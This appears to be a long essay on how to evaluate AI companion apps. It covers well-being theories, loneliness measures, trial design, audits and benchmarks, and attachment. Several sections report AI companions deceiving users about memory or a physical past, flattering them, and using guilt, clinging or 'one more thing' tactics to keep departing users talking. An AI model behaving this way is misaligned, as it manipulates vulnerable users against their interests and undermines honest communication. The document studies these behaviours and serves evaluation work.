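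Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a pleasant hour with a companion is good for the user whatever the companion is, and we only need to ask how long the pleasure lasts and what follows it. Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection. Another is that a hedonist who simply adds up pleasure has to say that a long enough life as an oyster, with very faint pleasure, would be better than eighty full human years. That hedonist would also have to say that enough mildly pleasant evenings with an app could outweigh a happy marriage.

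Desire theorists hold that people are better off when they get what they want. Many users plainly want to keep using their companions, but even on this view a renewed subscription is weak evidence of benefit. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that is free, gives no pleasure, and makes people want it badly every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire each day but seems no better off. Many desire theorists therefore give more weight to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if they knew all the facts. Knowledge matters because people can be content with the only life they know. The encyclopedia's example is a monk raised in a monastery who prefers to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. A teenager whose closest confidant has always been a companion may be in a similar position.

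Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people, but not because people enjoy or want them. Critics find it elitist to tell a contented person that she is missing something. One compromise is to count friendship as a benefit in itself, but only for people who enjoy or want it.

These theories have the same implications in many cases. A woman who is miserable, wishes she had never downloaded the app and has lost touch with her friends is worse off according to all of them. Their implications differ for a contented recluse who enjoys his companion and, on reflection, wants no other company. Only an objective list theorist has to think he is missing out. Researchers cannot settle with data whether he is, but they can measure something that matters on each theory and report the results separately, since a single combined score would hide the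 disagreement.

### Measures and what they miss

The most direct measure of pleasure is momentary mood, which participants report just before and just after a chat. It captures relief they may have forgotten by the following week, but it does not show whether the relief lasts. A companion that made people anxious between chats could also score well by calming them down when they chat.

According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companions can relieve momentary ("state") loneliness by making users feel heard, but the benefit is limited and can reverse depending on the user. For lasting loneliness, researchers often use the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its eight-item version includes statements about feeling left out and having no one to turn to, and also "I can find companionship when I want it". A heavy user might agree with that because she always has her phone, and her score would improve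 even if she had seen nobody. Whether the new score is valid or she has misread the statement depends on whether an AI companion counts as real company.

The Lubben Social Network Scale is more clearly about people, so it comes closer to measuring friendship as an objective good. Its six-item version covers how many relatives and friends the respondent hears from at least once a month, can confide in, and could ask for help. But because it counts people rather than the time spent with them, a man who went from seeing four friends every day to seeing them once a month would give the same answer about contact.

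The PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for depression, has nine items on symptoms over the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. People who start near zero have almost no room to improve, so a trial among healthy volunteers could miss a benefit that depressed people would get. The WHO-5 measures well-being over the same period, with five statements about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. None of the five mentions other people, and a contented recluse could get the best possible score on both questionnaires.

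When Kirk and colleagues gave British adults versions of all four scales, answers about depression, anxiety and general well-being formed one cluster, and answers about loneliness and social ties formed another. A trial that relies on the PHQ-9 and the WHO-5 therefore measures much the same thing twice and omits loneliness and social ties, where critics of companions most expect harm.

For that reason, it helps to record directly how many hours users spend with other people. Li and colleagues list objective tracking of this time among their four priorities for better measurement. Even in accurate records, an hour with a bullying flatmate would count the same as an hour with an old friend.

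Researchers can also ask users some months later whether, knowing what they know now, they would start again. The answer is probably the nearest practical substitute for an informed desire, and it lets users apply their own values. But people who have spent a lot of money and time on something are reluctant to call it a mistake, and those who still talk to a companion every night may find it hard to imagine life without it. People who have stopped are worth asking too. In the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 respondents had given up Character.AI.

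### The comparator

The effect of a companion on any of these measures is a difference:

*effect = outcome with the companion − outcome with the comparator*

The comparator is whatever the person does or receives instead of using the companion. Nobody can live the same month twice, so a randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance and compares the groups' averages. Comparing users with how they felt before they started is not enough, because many people probably download a companion at a low point, such as after a break-up, and would have felt better three months later anyway.

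Suppose a woman rates her evening with an AI companion 6 out of 10. The same companion has an effect of +1 if she would otherwise have scrolled through videos alone and rated the evening 5, but −2 if she would have gone to choir practice and rated it 8.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to three weeks with a therapy app, three weeks of talking to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, or no intervention. The app lowered depression scores on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people) compared with no intervention. The difference between the app and ChatGPT was 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The maker could truthfully advertise that its app works better than doing nothing, but the trial gives someone who already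 has ChatGPT no reason to switch.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools studies of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The chatbots beat books by 0.53 standard deviations across five studies but beat waiting lists by only 0.19 across three, though one might expect doing nothing to be the easiest comparator to beat. Two further studies found no clear difference from conventional care. The studies tested different chatbots on different people, which may explain the unexpected order. It is safer to vary the comparator within a single trial, as Kuta and colleagues did.

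Researchers can also choose an unfair comparator. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn that a lively chatbot may look effective beside a dull leaflet because it holds people's attention and raises their hopes. A comparator that contains some of the active ingredient can instead hide a real effect. To find out whether simulated affection helps, a researcher would need to compare the companion with a system that is just as responsive but shows no affection.

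That would be the wrong comparison for other decisions. A legislator considering a ban on companion apps needs to know what users would do instead, and many might move to a general-purpose assistant. For a lonely person without such an assistant, the realistic alternative may be watching television, even if that comparison seems unfair.

### When a companion replaces company

For most users the alternative is a mixture. They would have spent some of their companion time with other people and the rest alone. Let *b* be the benefit of an hour with the companion, compared with an hour alone. Let *v* be the worth of an hour with people, measured in the same way, and let *f* be the share of companion time that would otherwise have been human contact. An average hour of the alternative is then worth *f* × *v*, so

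*net benefit per hour = b − f × v*

With the invented values *b* = 0.3 and *v* = 1, an hour with people is worth more than three times an hour with the companion, and the companion helps only while *f* is below 0.3, or 18 minutes in every hour. For the man in his flat, *f* might be 0.05, which gives a gain of 0.25 per hour. For the girl who has left her classmates' lunch table, *f* might be 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.5 per hour.

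The break-even point is *b* divided by *v*, so it also depends on how good the user's time with other people is. If a user lives with a hostile family and an hour with them is worth only 0.2, the companion is a net benefit even if it replaces all of that time. If the companion leads a shy user to see more of other people, as Munn and Weijers hope, *f* is negative and the net benefit is greater than *b*.

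Real hours vary more than this. The first hour of an evening with a companion might replace television, and the fourth might replace dinner with friends. If *f* is 0.1 in the first hour and 0.5 in the fourth, the first is worth +0.2 and the fourth −0.2, and the user would do best to stop in between. An hour with a friend is probably also worth more to someone who gets only one a week. And a friend whose calls go unanswered may stop calling, a loss the hourly sum leaves out.

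Users cannot report *f* themselves, because it depends on what they would have done without the companion. Li and colleagues give this as one reason why displacement is hard to demonstrate. A randomised trial can estimate *f*. If participants with a companion spend an average of seven hours a week on it and 1.4 fewer hours with other people than the comparison group, *f* is 1.4 ÷ 7, or 0.2. An ordinary survey does not provide the data for that calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of Character.AI spent less time with people in person, but they measured that time only at the follow-up, and people who already had little company may have turned to the app for that reason.

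### How many people a trial needs

Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations and call it *d*, which lets them compare results from different scales. Suppose loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and companion users end up 1 point less lonely than the comparison group. Then *d* is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

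The smaller the effect, the more people a trial needs. As a rule of thumb,

*people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²*

With that many participants, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The difference between the averages of two groups of *n* people each has an uncertainty of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To meet both targets, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as this uncertainty. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) for *n* gives 15.7 ÷ *d*², which rounds to the rule's 16 ÷ *d*².

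Detecting an effect of 0.5 therefore takes 64 people per group, an effect of 0.2 takes 400, and an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 21 studies of adolescents and young adults and found an average reduction in distress of 0.35 standard deviations, which would take about 130 people per group to detect. A companion for people who are not already distressed may well have a smaller effect, so it seems wise to plan for 0.2.

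Kuta and colleagues ran a pilot trial that was not designed to find small differences. Each group had between 43 and 60 people, enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.6. The near-zero difference they found between the therapy app and ChatGPT therefore does not show that the two are equally good. The true difference could easily be 0.3 in either direction.

The rule assumes that researchers compare only final scores. If they also adjust for starting scores, they need fewer people, and only about half as many if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. Dropouts raise the number again. Zhang and colleagues heard back from 37% of their participants after a year, and at that rate a trial would have to start with nearly 1,100 people per group to finish with 400. Recruiting more people does not remove the bias that arises if those who leave are the ones the companion suited least.

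Companies with millions of users have the opposite problem, because their trials can find statistically significant effects that are too small for any user to notice. With 10,000 people in each group, they can detect an effect of 0.04, which is a fifth of a point on the loneliness scale above. Researchers should therefore decide before a trial how large an effect would matter. They should also plan to check how the effect varies between users, because a companion that made half its users less lonely and the other half lonelier by the same amount would have a *d* of zero, however large the trial.

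## Testing a companion for deception, flattery and manipulation

Evaluators audit an AI companion by posing as users in situations where it might lie, flatter or manipulate. They choose the situations, hold scripted conversations, classify the replies, and report how often each behavior occurs, along with the uncertainty in those rates. A mistake at any step can make the companion look better or worse than it is.

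### Choosing the situations

Each kind of misconduct needs a test situation that could prompt it, since a companion helping with a recipe has little occasion to lie about its past. To test for deception, an evaluator can sincerely ask whether a person is writing the replies, or ask what the companion did at the weekend. To test for flattery, she can describe a foolish plan or give only one side of a quarrel. To test for manipulation, she can try to log off, cancel a subscription or delete the app.

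For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues used a script to test five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher signed up, created a character, tried the features, paid for a subscription, and came back after breaks of 4 and 25 hours. The team marked up recordings of each visit. They found 61 places where an app gave a character inner states such as emotions or hunger, and 11 where it gave a character a past in the physical world. Paradot's character profiles list a job and a home city, and Replika shows a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. They also counted 25 false or misleading statements, including claims that a character's memory is "infinite".

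The claim about memory could deceive a buyer, who has no reason to take it as fiction. The home city is a harder case, because users may know it is made up. Evaluators can test it by stepping out of the story and asking a direct question. If the character still says it lives in Lisbon, it is keeping up a pretence that they have just asked it to drop.

Rauh and colleagues also told the characters that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most expressed sadness or asked the user to defend the decision, and Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" With only one such message per app, the test shows that these replies can occur in ordinary use, but not how often they do.

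### Letting the conversation run

Evaluators who send one message and read one reply will miss most problems. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 combinations of user, companion character and situation. A language model played the user, and ten models, including that one, each played the companion. The researchers looked for harms ranging from manipulation and control to sexual content and self-harm. On average, the companions behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange, 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. Only 16% of the harmful seven-exchange conversations were already harmful by the first reply.

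The failure rate could rise even if models did not give way under pressure, because a model that replies seven times has seven chances to fail. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the ten models, failed in 9% of the single exchanges. If every later reply had carried the same independent risk, it would have failed in 48% of the longest conversations, but it failed in 32%.

These rates come from a deliberately hostile test. The simulated user had instructions to push for one particular harm, and Liao and colleagues chose the simulator that provoked the most failures. Their figures are useful for comparing models. At seven exchanges, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 58%. To estimate how often ordinary users meet such replies, an evaluator would instead need a user who behaves normally, and preferably the same opening lines for every companion, so that differences in rates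 reflect the companions rather than the script.

### Classifying the replies

Somebody then has to decide whether "You're leaving already?" is a guilt trip or ordinary politeness. The usual safeguard is for two people to classify each reply separately and compare results. Their raw agreement can mislead when most replies are harmless. Two coders who each flag 10% of replies at random will agree on 82% of them, because both will pass 81% and both will flag 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

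*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If these coders agreed on 91% of replies, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

A language model can classify thousands of replies, provided that evaluators first check its labels against human ones. Liao and colleagues compared several models with human labels and chose Claude Sonnet 5, whose κ was 0.95. A judge that passes such a check may still be biased towards some systems. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) found that judge models gave systems from their own maker between 0.2 and 0.3 points extra on a ten-point scale. They therefore used judges from three companies. They also treated each score as the sum of the system's quality, a constant for the judge's strictness, and random error, which let them remove the effect of strictness.

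### Reporting the rates

A rate from a sample needs a margin of error. For a share *p* of *n* conversations, the usual 95% margin is

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

If a companion manipulates the evaluator in 60 of 200 conversations, the measured rate is 30%, and the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%.

This formula doesn't work when the evaluator finds no manipulative replies. It gives a margin of zero, as if 200 clean conversations guaranteed that the next would be clean too. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still give such a clean run 5% of the time. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So a companion with no manipulative replies in 200 conversations could still have a true rate of 1.5%. On a service whose users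 say goodbye 100,000 times a day, that would mean 1,500 manipulative replies a day. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, an evaluator would need 3,000 clean conversations.

Margins of error like these account only for chance variation in the sample, not for a badly chosen test situation or a coder who labels too many messages as guilt trips.

### What two benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test situations and scoring rules that lets evaluators compare systems. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one, *INTIMA*, from 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI. They identified 31 themes, such as giving the system a name, confiding grief or preferring it to people, and used language models to write 368 messages expressing them. They sent each message once to each of four models: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

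Another model, Qwen-3, rated every reply as low, medium or high on a list of traits. Some traits reinforce companionship: the tested model agrees too readily, talks as if it had feelings, tries to prolong the conversation, or presents itself as better than human company. Others maintain boundaries: it points the user towards other people, says it cannot replace a professional, mentions its limits as a program, or declines to play a human role.

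All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most of all and Phi-4 least. Few replies presented the system as better than human company. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, but their results support this only for some models. When messages mentioned loneliness, grief or mental illness, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more. But Claude was the most likely of the four to resist being treated as a person when users declared friendship or love, so a single overall score would have hidden its weakness with vulnerable users.

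*INTIMA* measures something close to what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking. A high score for reinforcing companionship does not prove misconduct, because Kaffee and colleagues count follow-up questions as a way to retain users, and good listeners ask them too.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how well companions support people. *CompanionBench* covers 28 models, each of which talked to 500 simulated users for 20 turns in Chinese and again in English. The team trained the simulator on real users' messages and gave each simulated user three layers of worries, hidden from the companion. The user reveals a deeper layer only when the companion responds with real understanding, and withdraws when it judges, lectures or rushes. In one example, a woman who is getting married next year says that the thought terrifies her. The warmest-sounding reply calls her fear normal and predicts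 that the couple will be very happy, but it makes her withdraw because she dreads hearing that she is overthinking it.

The judges scored ten abilities, including recognising emotions, keeping safe boundaries, staying with uncertainty, and challenging the user when needed. Every model did well on boundaries and safety, scoring at least 7.6 out of 10. Even the best models were weakest at helping users manage their emotions and at challenging them. The most common fault was offering warmth, such as empty encouragement, instead of help. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.78 out of 1 for its abilities, but 0.55 after the judges deducted points for such faults and for more serious ones, such as promising too much. The three models tuned for role-play all finished in the bottom five in both languages.

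That last result is a reason to be careful about choosing a companion by how convincingly it plays a character. However, Liu and colleagues have no human baseline, so nobody knows how a good friend or a trained counsellor would score. The same psychological theories also shaped both the simulated users and the scoring, so a model can score well by fitting those theories, whether or not it would suit a real person.

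### Flattery in real conversations

Flattery is hard to test because the evaluator has to know what praise or agreement the user deserved. If a man says his wife is being unreasonable, agreeing with him is flattery only if the agreement is unwarranted, and the evaluator has heard only his side. But the companion has heard only his side too, so a confident verdict is unwarranted whoever is right.

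Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) tested the company's own model for flattery. It randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A version of Claude then judged whether the replies pushed back where needed, held a position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and were frank. It found flattery in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the flattery (0.12 × 25% is 3 points out of the 9). In those conversations, for instance, Claude agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

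Claude also flattered users in 18% of conversations where they argued with it, compared with 9% where they didn't. Users argued most about relationships. An evaluator who accepts the companion's first answer will therefore underestimate how often it flatters users, and should object at least once.

To test newer models, Anthropic had them continue conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, as if the earlier replies were their own. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented examples of users pushing back, but it also changed much else and does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from those examples.

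These figures have the great advantage of coming from real users who did not know of any test. But the company graded its own product with its own model, and staff checked only a small subset by hand. Given Liu and colleagues' finding about favouritism, a judge from another company might have been stricter. An outsider with no access to private conversations can run a simpler check by describing the same quarrel in two separate chats, once as each person involved. If the companion assures both that they are right, it has flattered at least one of them.

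Before spring 2025, OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery. On 24 April it began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it scored well on the existing tests and the users who tried it first liked it.

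### Two hundred goodbyes to each of six apps

A goodbye is a useful moment to test for manipulation because the user has decided to leave, and the companion can either respect that decision or try to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of real conversations, farewells appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the collection, and were more likely in longer ones.

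The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to chat naturally. After four exchanges, it sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as a remark about logging off, and the researchers recorded the companion's next reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a fresh account or conversation each time. Two researchers classified every reply, and their agreement was at least 0.91 for each app on a scale where 1 is perfect.

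The replies classed as manipulative used six tactics. In 34% of them, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In 21% it implied that it would suffer if the user left, in 20% it pressed the user to answer a question, and in 16% it hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In 13% it described holding the user back or wrote as if the user needed its permission to go, and in 3% it carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

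| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | 52–66% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | 50–64% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | 25–37% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | 20–33% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9–18% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | 0–1.5% |

Based on the ranges from the two formulas above, the audit cannot distinguish PolyBuzz from Talkie, or Replika from Character.AI. It clearly distinguishes Chai from the four apps above it, and Flourish from all the others.

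The study's headline rate of 37.4% is correct if Flourish is excluded, because the other five apps gave 374 manipulative replies to 1,000 goodbyes. With Flourish included, the rate is 374 out of 1,200, or 31.2%. The abstract gives 43% for all six apps, which does not match the counts in the body of the paper. All these averages weight each app equally, however many people use it, so they do not describe the risk to a typical user.

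The rate also depends on how strictly we judge the replies. A friend might well respond to a goodbye with "Already?" without being manipulative. If we drop every reply that suggested the user was leaving too soon, at least 246 of the 1,000 remain. One in four is still high, and it includes replies that few people would defend, such as telling the user that they are not going anywhere.

### What such replies do to people

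Counting these replies in an audit does not show whether they keep people chatting, so De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

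| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (neutral) | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Says that they were only just getting acquainted | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
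| Says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The abstract says they raised engagement "by up to 14×", and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) repeated the figure just after mentioning time, messages and words together. The figure applies only to messages, and only to the most effective reply. Messages rose from 0.23 to 3.60, which is nearly 16 times as many, or an increase of more than 14 times the neutral figure. Time rose to about six times the neutral figure, and words to seven times.

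These multiples sound dramatic because people who received the neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply gained 82 seconds and about three messages, while the least effective gained 26 seconds and less than one message. These gains are trivial for one evening, but they may matter to a company that gains a minute from each of several million users every day.

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues then checked which of these ratings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not for the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a short retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment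 explained any of the extra engagement.

The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, users said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after 8 p.m.

Tracing a reply's effect through people's feelings has a weakness, because researchers randomly assigned the replies but could not assign how people felt about them. A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, provides cleaner evidence. De Freitas and colleagues compared the neutral farewell with the promise of one more thing, after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. After the longer chat, the promise raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment, which stayed at 57 or 58. The promise was as effective at keeping people in the conversation after the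 short chat as after the long one, so this tactic does not need an established bond.

The comparison between replies may overstate the effect of manipulation. A wish for a peaceful day closes the conversation, while all the manipulative replies leave it open. Some of the extra messages might have followed any reply that invited an answer, such as a friendly question about the user's evening. Including such a question in the test would help separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of inviting an answer.

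### Why users may not punish it

A company might drop these tactics on its own if they drove customers away. In another study, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a single exchange in which a user said goodbye and an imaginary app replied, then asked how they would react. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 70 after the reply in which it said it needed the user. People shown either of these last two replies were also much more inclined to criticise the app to others and to say the company deserved a lawsuit.

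When the companion said it had one more thing to say, participants' intention to quit was 43, no higher than after the neutral reply. Yet this reply had kept people longest, and participants recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral one. If real users react the same way, complaints and cancellations will discourage companies from clumsy manipulation but not from the most effective kind. However, the participants were imagining an app they had never used, and people with a companion of their own might be more forgiving or feel more betrayed.

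### What scripted goodbyes leave out

Most of the conversations in De Freitas and colleagues' collections contained no farewell, and their audit tested companions after only four exchanges with the user. A companion can also prolong a conversation long before the user tries to leave. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that her words had cheered him up, and she asked for more about how he was feeling. No single question of this kind looks manipulative, so an evaluator would have to compare whole conversations to see how readily each companion stops pursuing a subject.

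Paid strangers who chat with Jessie once also differ from someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Guilt had no measurable effect on the strangers, but people usually feel guilty within a relationship, so it could affect the long-term user much more. Real chat logs cover longer periods. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from people who had sometimes exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. Conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They also continued longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. But users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages, so the logs alone cannot establish that romance or false claims kept anyone talking.

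Role-play makes the rates hard to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A jealous vampire who bars the door may be giving his user the story she asked for, and Linky has a category for possessive and obsessive lovers. The audit counts the vampire's reply as coercion, although it might not bypass anyone's judgement. Evaluators could test each app twice, once with a plain, friendly character and once with a dramatic one. With the dramatic one, they could step out of the story to say that they really must go. That would be a much fairer test of whether the companion tries to stop users from leaving.

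The audit also cannot establish that a company intended any of this. De Freitas and colleagues treat the contrast between Flourish, which its maker designed for well-being, and the other apps as a sign that design matters. It probably does, but Flourish differs from them in many other ways, and one app is a small sample. Clinging replies could come from staff instructions, from training on users' approval, or from romantic fiction in the model's initial training text. De Freitas and colleagues do not identify the source, and an investigator would need to read the company's instructions to the model and its internal test results to find it. The effect on a user who stays up late is the same whatever the source, and the company can fix the behaviour once it knows about it.

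Companies keep updating their companions, so evaluators need to date each audit result, record the model version where possible, and repeat the audit after each major update.

An audit that finds no problems also doesn't show that a companion benefits its users. Liu and colleagues write of their own benchmark that "a high score is no safety warrant", and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see what people did after Claude advised them. Flourish let all 200 of its simulated users leave without trying to keep them, but GPT-4o wrote those users' messages, so the test could not measure whether the app made people less lonely or led them to neglect their friends.

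## Telling dependence from healthy attachment

People need their friends, so needing an AI companion isn't in itself a sign that something is wrong. A woman who calls her sister every evening, and feels lost when the sister goes abroad, relies on her in an ordinary way that many of us would envy. If evaluators counted every sign of need as harm, they would condemn any companion that people care about. They still have to consider need, though, to notice cases like a student who is still typing to his companion at three in the morning even though the conversation bores him. Psychologists have a fairly precise account of bonds like the one between the sisters, which helps to show how the student's case differs.

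### The markers of attachment

Attachment theory began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers. It holds that stress triggers an innate drive to seek out someone who makes us feel safe. Psychologists have since applied it to adult relationships, pets and celebrities, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies it to AI companions. The theory describes four markers of attachment. An attached person stays close to the other (proximity maintenance), suffers when they are parted (separation distress), turns to the other for comfort (safe haven) and feels secure enough to do things alone because they know the other is there (secure base).

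De Freitas finds some evidence for all four among users of companions. In interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it at lunch or before bed. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anybody except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Users have grieved when an update changed their companion. Another survey found that 12% of 1,060 American teenagers had used a companion for emotional or mental-health support. The evidence for a secure base is weaker, and De Freitas acknowledges that this is the most tentative of his four claims. In the same survey of teenagers, 18% had practised social interaction with a companion, but that does not show whether they then talked to more people.

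The claim that a secure base encourages exploration matters most for judging a companion. A contented user and a user who can't stop will both keep the app close, miss it when it is down and open it after a bad day. The difference should show in the rest of their lives. A toddler with a secure base crawls off to look at the other children and comes back when something frightens him. If a companion works like that, its users should see more people and try more things than they did before, but nobody has shown this convincingly yet.

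De Freitas also calls companions "hyper" attachment objects, meaning that they should provoke these responses unusually strongly. A celebrity doesn't answer, a dog can't talk, and a friend is sometimes busy or critical, while a companion answers at once, seems to understand, and rarely judges. The argument is plausible, but the closeness ratings come from people who were still using Replika, and those who felt nothing for it had probably left. The ratings therefore show that some users become very attached, but not that most people would.

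*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a relationship as an attachment only if there is evidence that the bond lasts, that the person keeps seeking contact, that separation distresses her and that the relationship matters to her. To check these, a study has to continue after the novelty wears off, record contact and interrupt it at some point. A company could test for distress at separation cheaply by asking users how they felt during a planned maintenance outage.

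Separation distress is hard to detect in chat logs because they record people while they have access to the companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found such distress in only two of the transcripts it had flagged for overreliance (2.8%), although it came up 27 times in those two. Users far more often let the AI settle emotional questions for them, such as whether they were overthinking a worry about a relationship. Attachment theory has no marker for this behavior. It deserves separate attention because someone can be very fond of a friend without letting him decide which of her feelings are reasonable.

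### Appeals to the user's care

People also bond by looking after others. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which moves us to seek comfort when we are distressed, from the caregiving system, which moves us to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. A companion can engage both by consoling a user after a bad day and by telling her that it has been lonely without her. De Freitas argues that this makes leaving harder, because she both gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to need her.

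People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that often expressed needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Other companions made their love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) developed a questionnaire with items on feeling guilty about neglecting the AI and wanting to comfort its negative emotions. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues include such appeals in a wider class of designs that exploit "the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to benefit the product at the user's expense.

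Current evidence makes it doubtful that appeals to care keep users from leaving more effectively than other tactics do. In De Freitas and his colleagues' experiment on farewells, the claim by Jessie, the AI companion, that it needed the user was the least effective of the five manipulative replies, but the participants had only just started talking to it.

De Freitas makes two predictions that would test the idea, but neither has been tested yet. If researchers first strengthen the bond, for example through weeks of conversation, appeals to care should delay people's departure by more. Feelings of responsibility for the companion should also help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers allow for how much comfort those users seek from it. He expects older people who have lost a spouse or a pet to be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look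 after. He expects the same of adolescents, because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their self-control.

If he is right, these appeals distort one of the better parts of friendship. Lott and Hasselberger pointed out that users of companions miss the chance to help someone else flourish. A companion that simulates distress seems to offer that chance, but the user's effort goes to a character that cannot benefit from it, and her real friends may get less of her help. De Freitas thinks attachment can be good for people and does not want to prevent it. He would keep the availability and the empathic replies and remove the simulated distress when someone tries to leave.

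### Rival tests of dependence

People can show most signs of attachment and still live well, so researchers have looked for signs of dependence that are incompatible with a good life. They have proposed several, and who counts as dependent varies with the sign used.

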